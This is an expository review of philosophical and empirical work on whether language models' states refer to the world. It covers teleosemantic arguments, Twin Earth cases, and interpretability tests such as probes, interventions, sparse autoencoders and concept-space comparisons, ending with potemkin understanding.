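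The selection condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière's most direct argument appeals to *preference tuning*, a part of post-training in which people compare answers and an algorithm makes the preferred ones more probable. Suppose a user asks which way an electron will move between two charged plates, and people prefer the answer "towards the positive plate" because it is true. The algorithm strengthens the internal states that led to this answer. On their view, those states survive because they carry information about how electrons behave, so carrying that information becomes their function. If a passage about positrons later triggers the same states and the model gives the wrong direction, those states have misrepresented the particle.

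### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The 2023 preprint relied mainly on human feedback of this kind. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objected that it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" made the difference between having meaning and lacking it, since feedback is not what makes the models so capable. Coelho Mollo and Millière answered that capability and meaning are separate, because many simple animals have meaningful internal states and a complex system might have none. That is a fair reply, but if feedback were the sole source of meaning, a model that has only been pretrained would have no states about electrons, even though it can already write competently about them.

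The version published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026 is less open to this objection. Its abstract bases the argument on the two general conditions and doesn't mention feedback. In their summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière still call the argument from fine-tuning their most straightforward one, but they also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough.

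They reason that people can describe one state of affairs in a huge number of ways. A model with limited capacity could not memorise every sentence that depends on the charge of an electron, so it would predict those sentences more efficiently with internal states that track the charge itself. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed states that track the board position, and these states affect which moves it predicts. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this argument to certain domains, because the rules of Othello constrain a list of moves far more strictly than anything constrains ordinary writing.

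### Are the states about electrons or about text?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, uses teleosemantics to argue instead that a pretrained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then shifts them towards representing what people believe.

In 1913 the physicist Robert Millikan published a value for the electron's charge that was about 0.6 per cent too low, and other physicists relied on it for years. A model trained on physics texts from the 1920s would lower its loss by predicting Millikan's figure. A state that led it to predict the true figure would raise the loss, so training would weaken that state. Human feedback has a similar problem, because judges who believed Millikan would prefer his figure. When the text or the judges are wrong, training therefore favours states that reproduce the error. If a state's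 function is whatever explains why it survived training, the function of the model's electron state seems to be to track what people write and believe about electrons.

The usual reply is that the overall goal of a selection process doesn't determine what each part of the resulting system represents. Evolution favours reproduction, but edge-detecting neurons represent edges, not offspring, because they helped animals reproduce by detecting edges. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish a model's immediate function, which is to predict the next token, from further functions it performs by doing so. Training a model to predict text doesn't by itself make every internal state about text. To work out what a state represents, we also need to know how it helped with the prediction.

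For most facts about electrons, there are two good explanations of how the state helped: it matched what physicists write, and it matched electrons. These are connected, since physicists write that electrons are negative because electrons are negative. Teleosemantics faces the same kind of choice with animals. A frog will strike at both flies and small dark pellets. Philosophers disagree about whether its visual state represents flies or small dark moving things, but they don't usually conclude that it represents only the frog's own retina.

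Natural selection favours frogs that detect real food, because a frog that strikes at pellets goes hungry. Pretraining, by contrast, doesn't penalise a model for repeating a false sentence that most writers accept. Pretraining is therefore a weak basis for reference to electrons, although it may be a good basis for reference to the board in Othello, where a list of legal moves can't be wrong about the board.

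Preference tuning is a better basis for reference to the world than the conference paper allows. A judge who follows instructions to reward accuracy is trying to pick the answer that is true, though her beliefs about which one that is may be wrong. If she discovered that Millikan's figure was wrong, she would say that she had chosen the wrong answer, not that the right answer had changed. Yet the algorithm receives only her choice, so it is still debatable whether the model's states have the function of tracking the facts or her beliefs about them. The difficulty is smaller when training doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot-control models whose training depends on whether their actions succeed. Such training could make a state about cups, but it has little to do with most expert terms.

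Another approach drops the requirement about selection and appeals to structure. The relations between a model's vectors for various particles might mirror real relations between the particles. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content*, argues that such a match is not enough by itself, but that it could ground content about the world if the model's use of it explained the model's success at the right sort of task. A model confined to text does not seem to perform such tasks, so the structural approach faces much the same doubt as the approach based on selection.

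Even if a model's states represent the world, they may not divide it up as people do. Coelho Mollo and Millière now take seriously the possibility that some of these contents are "alien", because the pressures that shaped them were so unlike those that shape human concepts. A state that researchers label "electron" might stand for a slightly different category that is useful for prediction. The model's word "electron" could still refer to electrons, because it inherited its reference from physicists, even if the state behind it stood for something else.

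### Does grounding need a living organism?

Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that training on text can't provide referential grounding at all. In his view, grounding begins when a living creature encounters things that matter to it. A cat stalking a mouse is connected to the mouse without using words. A child who learns the word "cat" has usually met cats already, so the word attaches to a connection she already has. Later she learns to use the word in general statements such as "cats are mammals", and she achieves reference when she can coordinate this use with the earlier one. A language model begins with the general statements and never encounters the things they describe.

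Cojocariu accepts that training is a genuine form of selection, but he asks what it selects for. Selection in frogs favours eating and escaping, and the frog itself starves if it represents things wrongly. Training a language model selects for suitable text. When human judges reward true answers, the model has contact with the world only through those judges.

He also distinguishes having causes in the world from responding to the world. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly goes away. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's states concerning fire, but no fire controls those states now. He imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. They soon associate the word "outside" with a lethal near-vacuum, and their talk about the weather is about dust storms instead of rain. The model keeps recommending going outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the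 settlers' writing.

The Mars example shows that a model's information can go out of date and that the model can't correct this unaided, but it doesn't show that the model's states are about nothing. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars, but such a map is still a map of Earth, which is why it is no use to the settlers.

Expert terms are also a problem for Cojocariu's account of human reference, because nobody encounters electrons as a child encounters cats. Physicists see their effects on instruments, and most other people only read or hear about them. Cojocariu could answer that people build the concept of an electron from simpler concepts that come from experience, as Harnad's learner does with "zebra". This would explain how people refer to electrons and would still exclude a model that has had no encounters of any kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say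 that models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend completely on other people's contact with the world.

The disagreement is therefore over whether the system that does the representing must itself have the contact with the world. Cojocariu thinks it must, mainly because teleosemantics gained its credibility from its application to animals, in which the same system always does both. That is a reason to be cautious about extending the theory, but it doesn't show that the extension is wrong. It is also hard to see what evidence could settle the matter, since he holds that no test conducted in language can distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language. He reports that sentences about particular encounters, like "the dog jumped onto the couch", form tighter clusters in models' vectors than general statements about dogs do. He interprets this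 as a trace of the writers' experience, but his opponents could equally cite it as information about the world that the model has picked up.

### A profile instead of a hook

Cojocariu denies that reference is a single link between a word and a thing. Rhee also finds that picture too simple, and thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière encourage it by describing representations as "hooking onto" the world. He proposes thinking of reference as a *referential profile*, an organised pattern of descriptions, distinctions, inferences and corrections that keeps people's use of a word directed at the same thing. The profile of "electron" would include the electron's charge and mass, its difference from a positron, and the inference that an atom becomes more negative when it gains an electron. Different contexts, such as a chemistry lesson and a repair manual for an electron microscope, use different parts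 of the same profile.

For people, profiles also draw on perception, memory and emotion. Rhee thinks that a model can have at most a derivative version, assembled from the traces that all this has left in language. He tries to say where in the model such a profile could be. In a single step of the computation, each output number $y_i$ is a weighted sum of the input numbers $x_j$:

$$y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j,\qquad \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}=W_{ij}$$

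The weight $W_{ij}$ is how much $y_i$ changes when $x_j$ increases by one. Training on many sentences about electrons changes many of these weights. Together they determine how a mention of electrons affects what the model writes next, though no single weight means "electron" or "negative".

Training also adjusts the possible next words against each other. If $z_v$ is the score the model gives to word $v$, $p(v)$ the resulting probability, and $L$ the loss on this one prediction, measured with natural logarithms, then

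$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}=p(v)-\mathbf{1}_{v=y}$$

where $y$ is the word that actually came next, and the last term is 1 for that word and 0 for every other. Suppose that after "The charge of an electron is", a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.6, "positive" 0.3 and "zero" 0.1. If the next word is "negative", the three values are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Training moves each score in the opposite direction, so it raises the score for "negative" and lowers the other two, "positive" most of all. One sentence thus slightly sharpens the contrast between an electron and a positively charged particle, and millions of sentences build up the profile.

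This helps with the earlier problem that a single electron state indicates only the topic of a passage. On Rhee's account, we should expect many states together, rather than one, to stand for electrons. But a profile can't fix reference by itself, since "water" would have the same profile on Earth and on Twin Earth, so Rhee still needs the history of the word. His proposal also doesn't remove the doubt about text, since a profile built from sentences could be a profile of how people write about electrons. It does explain how inherited reference could guide what a model does.

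### Internal and external causes

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the positions in this debate by two questions. The first is whether a model has only *inferential semantics*, which concerns relations between pieces of text, or also *referential semantics*, which concerns relations between text and the world. The second is whether referential semantics, if the model has it, comes from internal causes, such as the structure of the model's vectors, or external ones, such as the history of its training text. He finds five positions in the literature and adds his own.

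| Position | Inferential semantics | Reference from internal causes | Reference from external causes | Søgaard's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| Relations between words only | Yes | No | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Reference through structure | Yes | Yes | No | Søgaard's earlier work |
| Reference through communication chains | Yes | No | Yes | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch |
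| Reference in chatbots only | Yes | No | Only with human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2023 preprint |
| Søgaard's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Søgaard thinks that hardly anyone really holds the syntax-only position, because models draw inferences about sentences they can't have memorised. In his main argument against restricting reference to chatbots, he imagines a pretrained model already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning leaves every parameter unchanged. The restricted view implies that the fine-tuned model refers and the original doesn't. If people then copied both models across the internet, some of the identical files would refer and others would not, which he finds absurd.

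Externalists have accepted stranger results than this, since the two "water" models are also identical. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that an accidental duplicate of a trained model, like the one Wheeler imagined, would have no meaningful states. They also allow that a model that reached the same parameters through pretraining alone could have some of the trained model's meaningful states, but not those that depend on feedback. A counterfeit banknote can be physically identical to a real one, and nobody finds that absurd. The objection does show how heavily the 2023 argument relied on fine-tuning, which the 2026 argument from prediction relies on less.

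Søgaard also thinks external causes are not enough. He imagines two models trained on the same text from different random starting points. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on the word "slams" and the other on the name "Benny". Their histories are the same, so history can't explain why the first seems to understand more. The argument is convincing for understanding, but it doesn't show that the models differ in reference, since "door" could refer to doors in both models' output.

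His evidence for internal causes is that researchers can line up the vectors of text-only models with those of image models, often with a simple mathematical transformation. He calls this *weak* referential semantics because it connects words to another representation of the world, whereas *strong* referential semantics would connect them to the world itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière's classification would count this only as sensorimotor grounding. The weak kind also helps more with "beech" than with "electron", because there are many photographs of beeches.

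The sixth position allows the reference of different words to have different causes. Søgaard suggests that what colour terms refer to is naturally fixed by the structure of a model's vectors, and what proper names refer to by chains of communication. "Electron" plausibly needs both, although he doesn't discuss it. The history of physics links the word to electrons, and the model's internal structure determines whether the model can answer a new question about them. If that structure fitted positrons better, the word would still refer to electrons, but the model's states that produced the word might not.

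## How can researchers test what a model's term picks out?

Researchers have to examine a model's internal states to find out whether those behind its word "electron" fit electrons better than positrons. A correct sentence about electrons could come from states that track electrons, from states that track how physicists write, or from a memorised passage.

Such a test needs a standard for what counts as standing for something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions under which a model's activations represent a property:

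- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can be wrong about the property.

Harding gives an example using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explains the error only if some state in BERT normally carries information about parts of speech, the rest of the network uses that state, and the state was wrong this time.

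*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to information and use but drops the requirement that a state be able to misrepresent, arguing that a list for diagnosing representation doesn't need it. That requirement is worth keeping in tests of reference, because without it a state could count as standing for electrons when it only indicates them, as smoke indicates fire.

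### Linear probes

To build a probe, the kind of small classifier that Wang and colleagues used, a researcher runs many labelled examples through the model, records the vector $h$ for each, and trains the probe on some of them while leaving the model unchanged. The simplest kind is linear:

$$p(z\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)_z$$

The matrix $A$ has one row of weights for each label $z$, and $b$ is a list of constants. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The researcher then tests the probe on examples it has not seen.

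Harding uses a successful probe as the test of the information condition. If $Z$ is the true label, $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and $L$ is the probe's average loss on new examples, then

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)\ \ge\ H(Z)-L$$

With two equally common labels, the uncertainty is one bit. If the probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the label.

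A high score can mislead, however, because a probe with enough training examples may itself learn the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could achieve by memorising. Their probes used vectors from ELMo, an early language model, to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They call the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random tags *selectivity*.

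| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The linear and neural network probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, since that probe does nearly as well on meaningless tags. Ranking layers by selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on meaningless ones, can reverse the order that accuracy alone gives. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

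*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Researchers still use selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, presents it as a baseline for probes. But a control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on states from different points in a model's written reasoning. A probe could score well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state came, so the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same point. All 50 of their main probes still beat this control.

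### Maps, timelines and word associations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to look for a map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, took the vector at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear probe for latitude and longitude:

$$\hat W=\arg\min_{W}\ \|Y-XW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

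Here $X$ holds the vectors, $Y$ the true coordinates and $W$ the probe's weights. The term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights, which limits memorising. In the largest model, the predictions for new names accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in position. A similar probe accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in when historical figures died. For places within New York City, the predictions accounted for only 36 per cent of the variation in position.

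Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a model might record only which country each place is in. The probe could then learn where the countries are and put every place at the centre of its country, so the map would be in the probe, not the model. To check, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. The probe put the missing country in roughly the right direction but not in the right position, which they regarded as weak evidence that the model has a map of its own.

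Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test with fixed word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in position. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which specify the person or place a name refers to, accounted for 79 per cent for position and 80 per cent for year of death. On the same names, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters reached about 90 and 82 per cent, respectively.

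Knowing only a place's country would account for 96 per cent of the variation in position, so a high score mostly reflects sorting places by country. Within countries, even Llama-2 ordered places poorly. Barenholtz also looked for words that could reveal a place's position. The vectors for eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and the vectors for western places were closer to the names of American universities.

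Llama-2 located places more precisely than the article vectors, with a typical error of about 760 kilometres, compared with 2,450 for the vectors. Barenholtz concludes only that a successful probe can't distinguish a model of the world from word associations, not that language models lack such a model.

The same comparison matters for medical vocabulary, because many words typically appear near a disease term. Barenholtz applied it to pain. Other researchers had reported that the activations of 25 models distinguish sentences about pain from matched controls, with scores between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Averaged word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88 on that task, but only 0.66 to 0.71 at separating pain from intense pleasant experiences, whereas all 25 models separated the two. Comparing cases with similar vocabulary but different subjects is therefore the better test for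 an expert term.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains that maps and timelines appear so readily because the distance between two places mainly determines how often their names occur together, and the same is true of dates. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026), Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues recovered some of this structure from models' output vectors without training a probe.

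Names of nearby places occur together because the places share rivers, wars and railway lines, so word associations and geography are not rival explanations. A map built from word associations may still be a map of the world, but researchers have to do more than extract it from the model to find out whether the model uses it as one.

### Interventions

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, count anything a tester adds to interpret a model's states, such as a probe, as part of the measuring instrument. To see what the model itself does with a state, researchers change the state and run the model's later layers on the changed state.

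One kind of change, an *ablation*, removes information about a property. Harding requires that after the change $a$, every plausible probe $g$ is less certain about the property than before:

$$H\big(g(a(h))\big)>H\big(g(h)\big)$$

The change must also leave other information intact. If the model then does its task worse, it was using the changed information, which satisfies the use condition.

It is difficult to remove one piece of information from a model without disturbing others. Harding's example is "The man with the children ___ at us", which BERT correctly completes with "waves" rather than "wave". Suppose a researcher removes the information that "man" is singular, and BERT then finds both verbs equally likely. This could mean that BERT was using that information, or that the change also scrambled its record of which noun is the subject. The researcher therefore has to check that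 probes for other properties still give the same results.

To test the misrepresentation condition, Harding proposes starting from the model's mistakes. In the "waltzes" case, a researcher would find that the probe classifies the word as a verb, then change the model's state until the probe classifies it as a noun. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the original state had misrepresented the word.

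Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2 the title and creator of a famous work followed by "was written in 19", and fixed one neuron's activation at a series of values. This intervention changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, went further with the same family of models. He looked for a curve in the space of activations along which release dates vary, and then pushed the model's state towards a chosen year $z$:

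$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,\hat\phi(z)$$

Here $\hat\phi(z)$ is the point on the curve for that year and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. In tests on 1,400 songs, films and books, the push made years near the target more likely. It worked best around layers 8 and 14 of the model's 32 and had no effect from layer 20 on, presumably because the model had already used the information by then. The model still completed the sentence with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s.

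These experiments are good evidence for the use condition, but they don't test for misrepresentation in Harding's sense. To do that, researchers would need to take works the model dates wrongly and check whether pushing the model towards the true year corrects its answer.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers commonly assume a concept lies along one direction, in one layer, and is the same in every context. If any of these assumptions is false, an intervention may fail even though the model represents the concept. A successful intervention can also mislead, because a very strong one may change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

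### Sparse autoencoder features

With a probe, the researcher chooses the concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead looks for recurring patterns without labels. It is a second network, similar to the crosscoder that Bayazit and colleagues used, and it describes each activation vector as a sum of a few items from a long list of *features*:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

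$$\text{loss}=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_k f_k$$

The list $f$ is much longer than $h$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat h$ but penalizes every active feature, so nearly all features are zero for any given word. Researchers then name each feature from the passages that activate it most, as Bayazit and colleagues did.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in a Claude model that was active for text mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and for pictures of it. When they held the feature at a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge. Rhee treats features like this as indirect evidence for derivative reference in models, but says they don't show that models refer as people do.

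In the bridge example, the feature responds to the same subject in forms that share no words, so its behavior is harder to explain by vocabulary than a probe's success with place names. Strengthening the feature also shows that the model's output depends on it.

The names that researchers give features are less reliable. A feature whose strongest examples all concern beeches may also be weakly active for woodland in general, and someone who reads only the strongest examples will miss this. Researchers also choose the number of features, and a larger number tends to split one feature into several narrower ones. A single feature for trees might become separate features for beeches, timber and autumn leaves, without any change in the model. As Modell points out, concepts such as time and colour vary continuously, so they don't fit a scheme in which each concept is either present or absent.

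Still, a method that doesn't use labels could find categories that nobody thought to look for, so it is the most suitable of these methods for checking Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that some of a model's contents are alien.

### Comparing concept spaces

Researchers can also examine many terms at once and test whether the relations between them in the model match relations that people have measured in the world. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) uses colour because the distance between two colours on an established scale, CIELAB, reflects how different they look to people.

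Abdou and colleagues used data from 51 English speakers who had each named 330 colour samples. They took the 18 most common names and placed each one in the CIELAB colour space, at the average position of the samples people had given that name. They ranked all pairs of colours by similarity in CIELAB, ranked them again by the similarity of their vectors in each of three text-only models, and compared the rankings. The score is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

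BERT's best layer scored 0.26 when the colour names were taken from ordinary sentences. In both BERT and CIELAB, the colours nearest to violet included purple, lavender and pink. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the agreement disappeared. But fixed word vectors scored 0.23, and simple counts of neighbouring words scored up to 0.17, so on this measure BERT added little to what word associations already provided. A second test, which fitted a linear map from the names to the colours, showed a similar pattern.

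In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could connect a whole set of words to a world after seeing a few examples. They represented each world as a grid of zeros with a single 1 in it, written as text. A 1 at the top meant "north", and a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". The prompt contained about 20 solved examples, and the model had to name the direction in a new grid. In a harder version, the examples left out some directions and the model had to work them out. For colour words, the world was the three numbers that computers use to specify a colour.

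Because the model might have seen such grids and codes in training, Patel and Pavlick also tested it in worlds where they had rotated all the labels by the same amount, so that "north" meant east and "east" meant south. In other worlds, they assigned the labels at random. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-3.

| Task | True labels | Turned labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
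| Left, right, up, down and so on, in new grids | 45 | 44 | 16 |
| Compass directions, in new grids | 43 | 46 | 18 |
| Left, right, up, down and so on, some never shown | 28 | 27 | 13 |
| Compass directions, some never shown | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Colours, some never shown | 23 | 21 | 11 |

The much smaller GPT-2 models mostly did no better than guessing among the right kind of words. GPT-3's scores are low by today's standards, even with generous marking that counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". But GPT-3 did about equally well with true and turned labels, and much worse with random ones, so it must have relied on the relations between the words and not on memorised pairs of words and grids.

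Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, compared text-only models with models trained on images, which is the kind of evidence Søgaard relies on. They tested 14 of each. For each of several thousand concepts, they averaged the image model's vectors for many pictures and the language model's vectors for the name in many sentences. Using 70 per cent of the concepts, they found the rotation that best carries the picture vectors $A$ onto the word vectors $B$:

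$$\Omega=\arg\min_{R}\|RA-B\|\quad\text{with}\quad R^{T}R=I$$

A rotation doesn't change distances within a space, so it can align the two spaces only if they already have similar shapes. The researchers applied the rotation to the remaining concepts and checked which of 79,059 words lay nearest to each one.

With the best pair of models, the right word was among the nearest 100 for 64 per cent of concepts, compared with less than 1 per cent for every baseline. The right word was among the nearest ten for about a third of concepts and was the nearest for about one in twenty. Results were better with larger language models and worse for words with several meanings.

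Li and colleagues say that 100 neighbours correspond roughly to a coarse class of meanings. In one of their examples, the close neighbours of pictures of a royal palm included "royal palm" and "coconut palm", but also "elm tree", "lindens", "palazzo" and "palatial". The last two have little in common with "palm" except spelling. Matching at this level could show that a model places "beech" among the trees, but not that it distinguishes beeches from elms.

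Li and colleagues derived their rotation from concepts whose names people had already matched with pictures. They think their results undermine Bender and Koller's example of a model trained on text and unconnected photographs, but the model in that example has no such matches. In *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, the philosopher Sven Eichholtz objects that the methods for lining up the spaces introduce "semantic contamination", and the matched pairs look like a clear case of it.

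Scientific and medical terms are harder to test this way because few of them have an agreed scale like CIELAB. The closest recent work uses models trained on biological data instead of expert writing. Modell cites studies that found curves in such models corresponding to how species are related and how blood cells develop. To do the same for disease terms in a language model, researchers would need to measure how similar diseases are without relying on text about them, for example by comparing the genes or tissues they involve.

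### Testing "beech"

A combination of these methods could test whether the state behind a model's word "beech" tracks beeches, elms, or only sentences about trees.

A researcher could take botanists' field notes on real trees of confirmed species and delete the names. Some notes would describe the beech's triangular nuts in their bristly husk, and others the elm's papery winged seeds. She would train a probe to identify the species from the model's vectors for notes about bark and leaves, then test it on notes about seeds, so that it couldn't succeed by learning only that "smooth" goes with beeches. She would also shuffle the labels as a control, and repeat the test with averaged word vectors. If the model's vectors gave 95 per cent accuracy and the averaged vectors 88, word associations alone could explain most of the success.

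She would include some misleading names, such as "blue beech", an American name for a hornbeam, which is not a beech. She would also include "*Fagus sylvatica*", which names a beech without using the English word. Finally, she would strengthen the state while the model described an unnamed tree. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts.

| Test | Tracks beeches | Tracks elms | Tracks sentences about trees |
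|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on triangular nuts in a husk | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Notes on papery winged seeds | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Notes on a "blue beech" | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Text about "*Fagus sylvatica*" | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Strengthening the state | Adds details of beeches | Adds details of elms | Adds details of any tree |

A state that tracked only the word "beech" would give another pattern, active for "blue beech" and inactive for the notes without names.

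The researcher would test for misrepresentation by looking for notes on a beech that the model attributes to an elm. If the state was inactive on those notes, and activating it led the model to answer "beech", then the state misrepresented that tree and would meet all three of Harding's conditions.

Still, the model received only text in this test, so its state might track what botanists write about beeches rather than the trees themselves. The two differ only where botanists are wrong, as physicists were about the charge of the electron. A model that accepts photographs would allow a more direct test, but it would no longer test what text alone can provide.

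If the state instead turned out to track elms, the test would show that the model is badly informed about beeches, or that its state stands for the wrong tree. The model's word "beech" could still refer to beeches, as Putnam's did.

### Identical models and interchangeable referents

Externalism sets a limit on all these methods. The two models trained on the matching texts of Earth and Twin Earth would have identical weights, and the result of any test depends on only three things:

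$$\text{result}=T(\theta,x,y)$$

If two models have the same weights $\theta$, and a researcher tests them with the same inputs $x$ and labels $y$, every probe, intervention, feature and comparison will come out the same for both. Yet if the models' words inherit their reference, externalists would say that "water" refers to different liquids in the two models' output.

The labels don't help researchers determine whether a model's state tracks H₂O or XYZ. A researcher on Earth would label passages about the liquid in the lakes "water" and conclude that the state tracks H₂O. Her counterpart on Twin Earth would label the same passages the same way, get the same results, and conclude that it tracks XYZ.

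Someone who thinks meaning depends only on what is inside a system will say the tests missed nothing, because the models don't differ in meaning. An externalist would expect the result and wouldn't consider it a defect specific to language models, since a brain scan couldn't distinguish Putnam's two speakers either. The case also assumes that the training texts don't record the difference. Modern chemistry books from the two planets would describe different molecules, so models trained on them could differ in ways that a probe would detect.

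The tests described here do not examine a model's history. Quigley and Maynard leave the Twin Earth question open, since their method only compares a system with a standard that the tester has declared. They also distinguish evidence that a mechanism contributes to success now from evidence that training kept it because of that contribution. Their trials provided only the first kind of evidence. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of grounding requires that kind of history, so passing every test described here would not show that a model meets their selection condition.

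Comparisons of concept spaces have a further problem that doesn't depend on Twin Earth, which is that the same structure can fit the referents in more than one way. If six hues are spaced evenly around a wheel, moving every name one step around it gives each name a different colour but leaves all the distances between names unchanged. Rotation allows six arrangements, including the original, and flipping the wheel over allows six more. The distances alone therefore allow twelve ways of assigning the names, only one of which is right.

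Patel and Pavlick rotated the direction labels to rule out memorisation. GPT-3 did equally well with the rotated labels, which shows that it had learned how the directions are related. But the same result shows that those relations don't determine which way is north, so GPT-3 had to get that from the examples in the prompt.

Real domains are less regular than the colour wheel. Some parts of colour space contain more distinguishable shades than others, and an irregular shape may fit another well in only one way. Li and colleagues tried several algorithms for matching pictures to words without any known pairs, and all failed. But the algorithms could recover the correct matching when started from a slightly corrupted version of it, which led the researchers to think that enough random starts might eventually succeed.

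A single best fit would still not settle reference. It would be the best only among the candidates the researcher supplied, and XYZ would fit "water" as well as H₂O does. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman made a more general objection while criticizing Bertrand Russell's view that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that any collection of enough things can have a given structure if we are free to choose which relations between them count. Eichholtz similarly argues that a match in structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

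In practice, researchers choose among the possible assignments using examples, matched pairs or labels, which come from people who already use the words to refer. A match in structure therefore can't explain where reference comes from, although it can show how closely a model's concepts resemble those of the people who supplied the labels.

Researchers can test whether a model's internal states separate the cases that experts separate, whether they still do so when the wording changes, and whether the model's answers depend on those states. To establish what a word such as "beech" refers to, they also need evidence about where the training text came from and how its writers used the word. They can then test whether the states behind "beech" fit the trees it refers to. These tests don't show whether a model that defines "beech" correctly will also apply it correctly, so researchers need to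 test the model's answers as well.

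## Does a model that defines an expert term correctly also apply it correctly?

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models to define terms and then apply them. The definitions were nearly always right, but the applications were often wrong. Students who can define a term clearly can usually apply it, which is one reason exams ask for definitions. Developers also test language models on exams written for people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that these exams are valid tests of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

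### Keystone questions

People tend to misunderstand a concept in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore rule out the usual misunderstandings with a few well-chosen questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a *keystone*.

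They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$. For each string relevant to the concept, such as a proposed definition or example, $f$ gives 1 if the string is valid on that interpretation and 0 if it isn't. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone $S$ is then a minimal set of strings for which

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

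A person who gets everything in $S$ right must have the correct interpretation. This doesn't follow for a model, because its interpretation may lie outside $\mathcal{F}_h$. A model that gets the keystone right but misinterprets other strings has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake façades of Potemkin villages.

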